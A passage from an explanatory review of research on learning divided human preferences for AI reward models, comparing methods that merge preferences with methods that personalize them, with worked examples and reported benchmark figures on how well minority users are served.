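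Shirali and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B and three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained in the ordinary way ranked answers as the true average did in 89.6% of cases, and one trained on unanimous votes did so in 93.9%. For policies, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The researchers built the dataset by redrawing simulated votes on each pair until the groups agreed. Real annotators' votes can't be redrawn this way, so a developer would have to discard every divided vote. The researchers prove that with more than three groups, no method of this type can learn the correct policy without discarding those votes.

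They suggest the less wasteful approach of training a reward model for each group and then averaging the models. A developer who has those models could instead let users choose among them. Merging preferences well therefore requires much the same information as keeping them separate, so a lack of data about annotators is not a reason to prefer merging.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

A minority might accept less than MaxMin would give it if it could count on some influence. Kim, Zhang, Ozdaglar and Parrilo proposed a population-proportional rule in 2025, which Hollender and Kraiczy describe as a step towards proportional alignment. The simplest proportional rule draws answers at random according to their shares of support. Low-income students would then sometimes hear of the Pell Grant, but in any one conversation most of them would not.

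Proportionality has an advantage over the Borda count when annotators might misreport their preferences. If a rule picks an annotator at random and gives that person's favourite answer, nobody can gain by naming a different favourite. A false report changes the outcome only when the rule picks the annotator who made it, and that annotator then gets an answer they like less than their true favourite.

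The difficulty is learning annotators' favourite answers. Vote shares are enough to identify them when there are two answers, but may not be when there are three. Suppose half of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and a proportional policy would give A and C half the time each and never B. If half instead rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but the policy should give B and C half the time each and never A. To tell these populations apart, a developer would have to ask annotators for their favourite answer, or collect several comparisons from each person and record who made them.

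## How a distribution of preferences is learned

The kind of distribution a developer can learn also depends on whether it records who made each comparison. Of the three main families of methods, only user-conditioned rewards need that record.

| Method | What goes in | What training fits | What a user could select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Anonymous comparisons | A spread of scores for each answer | Nothing |
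| Pairwise calibrated rewards | The share of votes each answer won, with several votes per pair | A few complete rewards, each with a weight | One of the rewards |
| User-conditioned rewards | Several comparisons from each identified annotator | One shared model and a short code for each person | A code, usually worked out from a few comparisons |

### A spread of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for ordinary anonymous data. In its mean-and-variance version, the reward model returns two numbers for each answer, a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve. The method treats a vote between A and B as one random draw from each answer's curve, with the higher draw winning. A therefore wins with probability

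Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When an annotator chooses A, the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability.

If A's mean score is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of votes. If both are 2, it should win 64%. A single 64% result could also come from narrow curves with closer means, but each answer's curve has to fit all of its comparisons. An answer that splits the annotators gets mixed results against both good and bad answers, which only a large standard deviation can explain. In a test on artificial data, the method gave wide curves to the options that half the annotators valued highly and half valued at zero. Another version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two separate groups of annotators.

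To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, the researchers use

r² = (variance of the mean scores) / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each answer's curve)

An r² of 1 would mean that every answer had one definite score. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. By this measure, hidden context caused 47% of the variation in the combined data. The ten-score version gave lower values in the same order, at 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. r² is useful only for comparing datasets measured with the same version, because 0.53 was the result for the combined data in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other.

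The researchers also had to create much of the hidden context themselves. In the original data, a reward model could use the question to predict which standard applied, because most harmlessness questions were attempts to provoke harmful answers. So they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. The experiment shows that the method can detect a clash between two objectives, which may be easier than detecting differences between people.

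Even a perfectly estimated distribution wouldn't be enough to choose answers for individual users. A wide curve for a 356-word answer about necklaces doesn't show whether the person asking likes long answers. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated one user who preferred the more helpful answer and another who preferred the more honest one. On pairs where the two disagreed, distributional preference learning predicted their choices about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Inconsistent annotators can also widen a curve, so a wide one doesn't prove that there are two groups with different preferences. A system could still use a wide curve to decide when to ask users what they want.

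### Scoring by a low quantile

A developer training a single model for everyone can also use the spread, by scoring each answer by a low quantile instead of its mean. A low quantile is a score that only a small part of the curve falls below. For a bell curve, the 1% quantile is μ − 2.33σ. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 then scores −0.33, while a less contested answer with a mean of only 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores higher, at 0.53.

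Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A harmful answer may do well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, which widens its distribution of scores. With the ten-score version, the harmful answer scored higher in 32% of pairs when answers were compared by their mean, and in 13% when they were compared by their 1% quantile. A standard reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score in 25% of pairs. The method's accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary questions was 66% with either the mean or the quantile.

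The drawback is that a few objectors can block an answer that nearly everyone wants. If a model learned the students' utilities exactly in the Pell Grant case, mentioning the grant would have a 1% quantile of −1, its value to high-income students. Leaving it out would score 0 and so rank higher, even if only 2% of students were high-income.

### A few rewards with weights

A user can select only from complete rewards, which rank every answer by one consistent standard. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a small set of these without knowing who the annotators are. Each reward has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For any pair of answers, each reward puts its whole weight behind the answer it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if the total weight behind an answer equals the share of annotators who prefer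 it. The calibration error is the average over all pairs of

(weight behind A − share of annotators who prefer A)²

When annotators split 60/40 between two answers, a single reward must assign all the weight to one answer. If that is the majority's choice, the error is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Two rewards that rank the answers in opposite orders, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, have no error. The developer can train a policy on each reward and let users choose which policy to use.

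This measure puts single rewards at a disadvantage because it ignores the size of the gap between scores, which is how a Bradley–Terry reward represents a 60/40 split. But a single reward can't produce both a policy that reliably gives the majority's answer and one that reliably gives the minority's.

### How many rewards are needed?

Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of 1/(4ε) rewards, rounded up, is enough to achieve a calibration error of ε, however many annotators there are.

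Their proof works by picking k annotators at random and giving each one's reward a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share among the k annotators estimates p with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since this bound holds on average across random sets, at least one set must meet it. Five rewards are therefore enough for an average squared error of 0.05, and 25 are enough for 0.01, which is equivalent to missing every vote share by ten percentage points.

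Developers can't use the proof to find the set, because they never see any annotator's complete reward. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single question with a finite list of answers and exactly known vote shares. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Some combinations of vote shares can't come from people with consistent rankings. For example, it's impossible for 70% to prefer A to B, 70% to prefer B to C and 70% to prefer C to A. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than 200%, and these total 210%. Contradictions like this are easy to spot among three answers but hard to rule out in a long list. A fast method for finding perfectly calibrated sets could also be used to detect every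 such contradiction quickly. The theorem doesn't exclude fast methods that come close to calibration.

### Training the rewards

Halpern and colleagues use a practical procedure that adds one reward at a time:

1. Train a reward on the annotators' vote shares, not on majority labels.
2. For each pair, take the share of annotators who prefer an answer and subtract the weight currently behind it.
3. Train another reward to fit these differences. If the first reward backs the majority on a 60/40 pair, the difference is −0.4, which pushes the new reward towards the other answer.
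4. Add the new reward, readjust all the weights to minimize the error, and return to step 2.

They fitted eight rewards to each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting each time from a version of Llama-3-8B. On questions held out from training, sets of two to four rewards had a lower error than a single reward that always sided with the majority. The gains tapered off at about six rewards. The comparison was demanding because no real reward model would identify the majority's choice every time, but it left out the probabilities that a single Bradley–Terry reward can predict. Also, the "annotators" in the largest dataset were ten reward models.

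The small number of votes per pair also makes calibration hard to measure. If four annotators come from a population that splits 60/40, the average squared error of their vote share is 0.6 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.06. Even a perfectly calibrated set would appear to have that much error on such pairs.

The finished rewards come without labels, so someone has to work out what kind of answer each one scores highly before users can choose between them. In one of the paper's examples, five rewards each selected the best of 100 answers to a question about whether the Bible is based on facts. All five selected answers were cautious and differed mainly in emphasis and length. A user could choose a shorter answer, but not one that took a believer's or a sceptic's view. This may be due more to the model that wrote the 100 answers than to the rewards, which could only select from what it produced.

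### Removing outliers

A calibrated set could include a reward for behaviour that most people would strongly reject. To find such rewards, Halpern and colleagues compute a disagreement score, the probability that a reward and a randomly chosen annotator prefer different answers on a random pair. They call a reward an outlier if its score is above

β × (lowest achievable score) + (β + 1)√ε

where ε is the set's calibration error and the developer chooses β, which must be at least 2. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. Removing them leaves a set with an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

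These guarantees are useful only when people mostly agree. In the MultiPref data, an average of 63% of annotators sided with the majority, so even the best single reward would disagree with annotators about 37% of the time. If β were 3, the threshold would exceed 100%, so no reward could be an outlier. If β were 2, the theorem would allow outliers to hold all the weight.

Where people mostly agree, pruning could remove the reward that represents a very small minority. If 2% of annotators oppose everyone else on many pairs, and one reward with a weight of 0.02 represents them, its high disagreement score makes it a likely candidate for removal. Removing it raises the weight behind the majority's answer on those pairs from 0.98 to 1, which adds an error of only 0.0004 (0.02²). Training may also miss such a group from the start. A set of rewards could leave out any group of up to 10% of annotators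 and still have an error of no more than 0.01.

The disagreement score also doesn't reflect what the disagreement is about. A reward that reflects a small religious community's views on many everyday questions could score worse than one that differs from the majority only on a few requests for dangerous instructions. So developers who want to exclude dangerous rewards would have to examine what each reward favours.

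### Rewards that depend on the user

When the data show who made each comparison, a developer can fit a reward model that takes a short list of numbers representing that person as an extra input. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that people's rewards should share some structure because a single pooled reward is biased when preferences differ, while a separate reward for each person has too little data to be accurate.

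Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a few basis rewards that everyone shares and a set of weights for each user. With two basis rewards, a user's reward for an answer is

r(answer) = w₁ × R₁(answer) + w₂ × R₂(answer)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose the long answer about necklaces scores 2 on R₁ and 0 on R₂, and the short one scores 0 and 1. For a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the long answer has a reward of 1.8 and the short one 0.1, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 85% chance that the user chooses the long one. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8, and the user has a 60% chance of choosing the short one. Training fits the basis rewards and everybody's weights together. For a new user, the basis rewards stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. The developer can train one policy for each basis reward and combine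 the policies to suit a user's weights.

One version of the method in *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each answer as a point in a space and gives each user an ideal point. Answers closer to the ideal point get higher rewards. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share, so the method again has to learn only a few weights for a new user.

Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning needs no fitting for a new user. It works as follows:

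1. A network called an encoder takes several comparisons by the same person and returns a probability distribution over possible codes.
2. The reward model takes an answer and a code drawn from that distribution, and returns a score.
3. Training rewards accurate predictions of the person's choices, with a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard distribution.
4. A new user answers a few comparisons, between two and eight in the language experiments, and the encoder supplies a code.

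Different codes can produce scores on very different scales, so the researchers replace each score with the average probability that this user would prefer the answer to the others. This amounts to a Borda count for one person. They also developed a method for picking the comparisons that reveal most about a user's code. In simulated robot tasks, this method achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

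### Tests on simulated users

These methods work well when users differ in simple ways. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, most users preferred longer summaries of Reddit posts and a minority preferred shorter ones. After ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted their choices with 92% accuracy, while a shared model reached 55%. But the researchers had defined the groups by summary length alone, so PAL had only one obvious trait to learn.

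Poddar and colleagues tested their method with GPT-2 on two users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. It reached 75% accuracy, while a shared reward model reached 50%. With four types of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so a shared model had little chance of doing well.

Real users are less consistent than simulated ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. This is the rate we would expect if each choice matched a stable preference with 80% probability, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If there were only two types of user, and they preferred different options in every comparison, three such choices would identify the right type 90% of the time and ten would 98% of the time. Telling more types apart would take more comparisons, especially if the types agreed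 on many of them.

### What a user could select

A user could in principle pick any code, but the numbers would mean little to them. Freedman (2026) notes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that learned basis rewards aren't inherently interpretable, and Bose and colleagues expect users to find it hard to specify the weights they want. In practice, the system would infer the code from the user's answers to some comparisons. This is closer to explicit choice than inferring it from their chat history, because the user knows they are expressing a preference. But they can't inspect or correct the result as easily as they could a setting for short answers.

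A developer can also use these rewards to merge preferences. In Freedman's design, a "jury" of personal rewards ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the one everyone receives. To keep up with changing values, the developer collects a few comparisons from new people and fits their weights on the existing basis rewards.

### What anonymous votes can't reveal

Halpern and colleagues prefer not to use annotators' identities, partly because people's preferences change with context and small groups provide little data. But anonymous votes don't show which preferences come from the same person.

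Suppose annotators split 50/50 on whether an answer should be long or short, and also on whether a model should comply with a borderline request or refuse it. Either of two very different populations could produce these votes.

| | Half the population wants | The other half wants |
|---|---|---|
| Matched views | Long answers, compliance | Short answers, refusal |
| Crossed views | Long answers, refusal | Short answers, compliance |

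A set of two equally weighted rewards, one favouring long answers and compliance and the other favouring short answers and refusal, is perfectly calibrated for both populations. In the matched population, everyone can choose a reward that suits them on both questions. In the crossed population, where people who like long answers prefer refusal and people who like short answers prefer compliance, each reward suits each person on only one question. A single shared model that gave long, compliant answers would serve this population equally well. So even with a perfectly calibrated set of rewards, letting each user choose can be no better than giving everyone the same model.

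Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can fit the same votes, and they aim only to find a calibrated one. Calibration is enough if a system draws a reward at random for each question, because each answer then appears as often as annotators favour it, but not if a user selects one reward and keeps it for every question.

The developer needs to know how the same person answered different questions. Recording this may take little effort, since a random number for each annotator is enough to link their answers. Collecting more anonymous votes wouldn't provide this information, and asking annotators the same question twice would show only how firm their views on that question are. If 300 annotators each judge 40 pairs, they can provide four votes on each of 3,000 pairs. The same 12,000 judgments can train a calibrated set if the answers are unlinked, or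 user-conditioned rewards if they are linked.

Before personalizing, a developer also has to know whether a disagreement is worth preserving. Saravanan and colleagues propose asking the user when many annotators have no clear preference, personalizing when disagreement persists, and averaging otherwise. In simulations with 512 anonymous votes per question, a program choosing among these three actions did little better than chance. It became reliable after the researchers added up to 64 pairs of repeated judgments and 64 votes that allowed abstention. Their worst-case guarantee requires about 9,000 pairs of repeated judgments for 95% confidence on one question in the same simulation. Most preference datasets have only a few votes per question.

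Stronger assumptions can sometimes replace the missing identities. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a toy experiment that recovered two annotators' separate preferences from comparisons that weren't labelled by annotator. The researchers built in the correct number of annotators and the correct formula for how the annotators made choices, neither of which a developer working with real people knows.

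Preferences can also be learned from response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that a person weighing two answers accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, and then chooses. A faster choice therefore suggests a stronger preference. Under this model, a developer can estimate the population's average preference from anonymous choices and response times together, but not from choices alone. In the Pell Grant case, quick votes from low-income students could show how much the information matters to them. But the method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, and some annotators may be more cautious than others. It also estimates only an average, so it would help a developer merge preferences but not decide which ones to offer together.

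## Which design serves minorities better

Keeping preferences separate helps people with minority preferences only if the system learns what they want and recognizes them when they ask a question. Both tasks are harder when few annotators share their preferences. Most experiments on the subject test reward models rather than finished AI models. Researchers take pairs of answers for which they know a user's preference and count how often the reward model scores that user's choice higher. Guessing would be right half the time. A shared reward model can do much worse than that for people who usually disagree with the majority, because it favours the majority's answer.

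### The PAFO experiments

In *PAFO* (June 2026), Zhao and colleagues compared seven ways of training a reward model, in experiments where none of the users were real people.

Their first dataset, adapted from the Personal-LLM benchmark, has 100 simulated users. Each question comes with eight answers, all scored by ten existing reward models. The researchers created each user by drawing random weights for the ten reward models. The user prefers the answer with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest. The draw puts almost all of a user's weight on a single reward model, so the 100 users amount to about ten types. For each user, the researchers calculated how often the other users would make the same choices. They defined the minority as the 15 users whose choices the others shared least often.

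The second dataset, DSP, has 500 simulated users who each prefer one style of answer. Of these users, 60% prefer academic answers, 25% prefer business answers, and 5% each prefer literary, entertaining and plain answers. The three smallest groups make up the minority. For example, one user in the literary group asks what a job hunt requires and would like the answer in rhyme.

Each user supplied 20 pairs for training. The methods were:

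- a standard Bradley–Terry reward model
- variational preference learning, Poddar and colleagues' method for working out a user's code from a few comparisons
- Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a separate network to predict a person's choices from examples of earlier ones
- learned user codes, the method of Li, Lipton and Liu that PRISM-X also tested
- learned codes with a penalty for treating users unequally
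- learned codes with extra weight on the minority's data
- PAFO itself

PAFO also starts from learned codes. It trains one model on everybody's data, which the majority dominates, and then trains copies of that model further on the minority groups' data to produce a specialist for each group. For each pair, a final model learns to match both the user's original choice and the probability given by the specialist for that user's group. PAFO needs group labels only during training.

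| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Learned codes | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Learned codes, penalty | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| Learned codes, extra weight | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
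| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On Personal-LLM, two of the personalized methods served the minority worse than the standard model did. The standard model scored 56.7% on the minority's test pairs, one personalized method scored 50.3%, and GPO scored 34.0%. There were only 300 of these pairs, so the gap between 56.7% and 50.3% is 19 pairs and could be chance. GPO's much lower score is much less likely to be.

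It isn't clear whether the standard model received the user's history. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the usual RLHF reward model, which would receive only a question and an answer. But their formula for the training loss includes the history, and the only prompt template in the paper begins with answers the user liked. If the standard model did receive the history, the table compares personalized models with one another and is weaker evidence about merging.

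The DSP scores don't establish which design serves minorities better. A model that ignored the user and ranked the five styles by popularity would choose correctly for the minority 25% of the time, not far below the standard model's 31.5%. But variational preference learning and GPO, which are designed to use information about the user, did about as badly.

Most of the minority's gain came from the learned codes, which raised its accuracy over the standard model by 14 points on Personal-LLM and 38 on DSP. PAFO added about 5 points on each, which on Personal-LLM amounts to 14 test pairs. The majority lost almost no accuracy, consistent with Gârbacea's Pareto claim, although giving the minority's data extra weight lowered the DSP majority's accuracy by 2 points.

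### Why common preferences dominate personalized models

A system that has little data about a user does best on average by treating them like most people. Suppose that 85% of users prefer long answers, 15% prefer short ones, and each choice a user makes matches their preference 80% of the time. Going by the majority of three choices from a new user, the system classifies 90% of each group correctly, as in the earlier calculation.

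A system trained to minimize errors will also account for most users liking long answers. Choosing the short answer twice and the long answer once multiplies the odds that a user belongs to the minority by four, but those odds started at 15 to 85, so the user is still more likely to belong to the majority. The system will therefore classify someone as preferring short answers only if they choose the short answer all three times.

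| | Majority identified | Minority identified | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going by the three choices alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Also using the size of each group | 99% | 51% | 92% |

Overall accuracy rises by 2 points, but nearly half of the minority now gets the wrong answers. More choices from each user would shrink the difference, so the problem is worst for new users and people who rarely give feedback.

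Zhao and colleagues point to a second cause. Training adds up the errors on all pairs, so common preferences have more influence on the parts of the model everyone shares. In the Personal-LLM experiment, the minority supplied 300 of the 2,000 training pairs. A user's code can only draw on patterns the shared network has learned, so no code will produce what the minority likes if the network has barely learned it.

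The next stage of training can add to the imbalance. In a common method, the policy writes several answers to a question and learns from how each one's reward compares with the batch average. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours preferences that are common or easy to satisfy. Suppose that users who want highly technical answers usually give a reward of about 0.3, and that every answer in a batch written for one of them scores 0.5. These answers are unusually good for this kind of user, but the policy learns nothing from them because their rewards are all the same.

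Wang and colleagues instead compare each reward with the past average for users with similar preferences, which in this example would reinforce all the answers. In a test on real people's film-watching histories, the change raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8% when picking a person's next film out of four candidates. These figures are averages over all users, so the gain for those with unusual tastes could be larger or smaller.

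### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, using three datasets with very different amounts of disagreement. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with deliberately opposed preferences about expertise, detail and style. Their version of Personal-LLM has eight simulated users, each following one existing reward model. TL;DR contains five real annotators' judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. At least one user dissented on every pair of responses in P-SOUPS, on 87% of pairs in Personal-LLM and on 49% in TL;DR.

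The table gives the average accuracy of six of the eight methods when they had the most training data. The other two were an existing reward model without further training and a language model given examples of the user's earlier choices.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Shared model that also receives a user ID | 50% | 72% | 61% |
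| Variational preference learning | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Learned codes | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Dong and colleagues report differences between methods of up to 36%, which matches the gap on P-SOUPS between learned codes and the model that received a user ID. A shared model can hardly do well on that dataset, because every preference in it has an opposite. Among the real annotators, who agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, learned codes beat the shared model by only 4 points, and separate reward models did slightly worse than the shared one.

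The researchers define a preference minority as a user who agrees with the majority less than half the time. TL;DR had none, and Personal-LLM had one, User 8, who agreed with the majority on 33% of pairs. The researchers reported each user's accuracy separately.

| Method | User 8 | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 35% | 77% |
| Shared model that also receives a user ID | 36% | 79% |
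| Variational preference learning | 35% | 77% |
| Learned codes | 57% | 88% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 71% | 82% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

The shared model was wrong about User 8's preferences nearly two thirds of the time. Learned codes helped the other users most, because they let similar users benefit from each other's data, but User 8 had no similar users and did better with a separate model. Variational preference learning had the same accuracy as the shared model for each of the eight users, which suggests it learned nothing about them as individuals.

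GPO served User 8 best of all, yet it served the minority worst in Zhao and colleagues' version of the same benchmark. The two experiments used different numbers of users, base models and amounts of data. Dong and colleagues had thousands of pairs per user, while Zhao and colleagues had 20. So neither experiment shows that a particular method is reliably good for minorities. In both, learned codes beat a standard model for the minority, but variational preference learning didn't.

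### New users and small communities

Dong and colleagues also tested users who were not in the training data. With 30 comparisons from each new user, GPO reached 83% accuracy on Personal-LLM, close to the 85% of a separate model trained on a full set of data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave only 73%, slightly below the shared model's 74%. These users were simulated and never contradicted themselves, so 30 comparisons from a real person would contain less information.

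A developer could pool scarce data by learning the preferences of communities instead of individuals. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) proposes this as a middle way and tests 17 language models on 6,919 Reddit communities. Given a description of a community, each model had to pick its favourite from an average of four replies. The best model was right 40% of the time. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, so moving from individuals to groups doesn't remove the disadvantage of being rare. Some of the drop may come from the measure, because votes in a small community are a noisier guide to what its members like. A small community also doesn't necessarily hold minority preferences.

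### Safety and reasoning

Personalization might also weaken abilities that everyone relies on. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that did well on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models judge answers, and trained it further on each dataset. They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, which they call a "personalization tax".

| | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% |
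| P-SOUPS, shared | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% |
| Personal-LLM, shared | 83% | 75% |
| Personal-LLM, separate models | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR, shared | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% |

The name is misleading, because the shared model lost more than the separate ones on every dataset. The losses seem to come from further training on this kind of data. They may be greatest for a shared model on P-SOUPS because contradictory choices give it nothing consistent to learn. The results justify retesting any reward model after training it on contested preferences, but they don't favor merging.

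### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all the evidence so far that personalization helps minorities comes from simulated users with fixed preferences, whose creators decided how many of them would be unusual. PRISM-X used a different kind of simulation. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each human participant, given the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how AI should behave.

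The simulated participants ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones on average, but they were much worse at reproducing individual choices. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the models, its favourite matched the real person's 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it read the person's actual conversations, they matched 40% of the time, far below the 69% rate at which people's own ratings and rankings agreed. The simulated participants were also far more alike than the real ones.

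A simulation can therefore be accurate on average and still be inaccurate for people with unusual preferences. This doesn't directly discredit Personal-LLM, whose simulated users follow reward models rather than imitate particular people. But it makes the small gains among real people in TL;DR and PRISM-X a better indication of what to expect than the large gains on P-SOUPS and DSP. Neither the TL;DR study nor PRISM-X has a separate result for people with minority preferences.

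### Preferences the data never offered

Annotators can choose only among the answers they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, a religious annotator can only say which secular answer is better.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, studied how often this happens. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, on topics such as productivity and travel. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The researchers selected the other three to represent opposite values and a balance between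 them.

They focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. A choice scored 0 at the traditional or survival end, 0.5 for a balanced answer and 1 at the secular-rational or self-expression end. In every country, people's average scores spread widely around the middle. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to score the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner.

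The study's best-known figure is that the models matched only 41% of human preferences. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model output on both dimensions, not the share of model answers that people liked. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, so it omits occasions when people were content with what a model normally produces. Each person's score on a dimension is also imprecise because it averages only about seven choices. These problems affect the 41% more than the broader finding that people spread out around the middle while models cluster on one side.

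Most developers create candidate answers by sampling several times from one or more models. When the researchers drew four answers this way, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. When they then asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", without naming any values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

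To test how much this helps training, they took questions from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the candidate that best fitted a given value. They trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the 8-billion-parameter model's answers fitted the value better after direct preference optimization. A result of 50% means training made no difference.

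| Value | Four samples from one model | Samples from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Asking one model for variety worked better than sampling from 21 models. This helped much less with a method that only puts examples of past choices in the prompt, where the same model reached 53% for traditional values and 43% for survival values. GPT-4o made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these values as GPT-4o understands them, but not how satisfied traditional users would be.

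Both designs depend on this variety, because neither MaxMin nor per-user selection can learn a preference for an answer that annotators were never offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues have published Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, built from varied candidates. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, and comparisons by the same person are linked, which methods based on user codes require.

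### The cost of misidentifying users

Even a system that has learned what each group wants must decide which group a user belongs to. In the Pell Grant case, a mention of the grant is worth 20 to the low-income students, who make up 20% of the total, and −1 to everyone else. Suppose the assistant sorts each student correctly with probability q and mentions the grant only to those it takes to have low incomes. The average benefit is

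0.2 × 20 × q − 0.8 × 1 × (1 − q) = 4.8q − 0.8

Mentioning the grant to everybody gives an average of 3.2. Selection does better only if q is above 4/4.8, or about 0.83.

Low-income students get an average of 20q from selection and 20 from the constant mention, so they do better with the constant mention unless q is 1. All the benefit of selection goes to high-income students, who no longer have to read about a grant they can't get.

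The threshold depends on the assumed numbers. If the mention is worth b to a share s of users and costs the others c each, and mentioning it to everyone is better than silence, selection wins on average when

q > s·b / (s·b + (1 − s)·c)

| Value of the mention to a low-income student | Accuracy that selection needs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 56% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 96% |

The more a mistake would harm the minority, the more accurate the system has to be. When both groups have the same amount at stake, its accuracy must exceed the larger group's share of users, as in the earlier example about answer length.

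These comparisons assume a shared model that already does what the minority needs. Standard training on the students' votes instead produces a model that stays silent, which is worth 0 to everyone. Compared with silence, selection helps low-income students at any accuracy above zero, and it raises the average once q exceeds 1/6. A minority can therefore do much better under selection than under an ordinary merged reward, though it may do worse than under a shared model designed with its needs in mind.

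Zhao and colleagues' figures allow a similar calculation for a case in which no single model suits both groups. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist was right on 86.7% of the minority's pairs and 74.5% of the majority's, while the learned-code model trained on everyone was right on 70.3% of the minority's and 89.3% of the majority's. A system could try to send each user to the model that suits their group better. Accuracy for the minority would be higher than under PAFO if the system recognized more than 29% of minority users. But if it made mistakes equally often in both groups, overall accuracy would exceed PAFO's only if it sorted at least 98% of users correctly, because its mistakes would send many majority users to a model that doesn't suit them.

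### Which way the errors fall

Overall accuracy can also be high when one group gets most of the errors. Suppose the college assistant recognizes 99% of high-income students but only 51% of low-income ones, the rates from the example of the three choices. It identifies 90% of all students correctly, well above the 83% threshold. But the average benefit is about 2.0, because most of the mistakes affect the students who lose the most from them.

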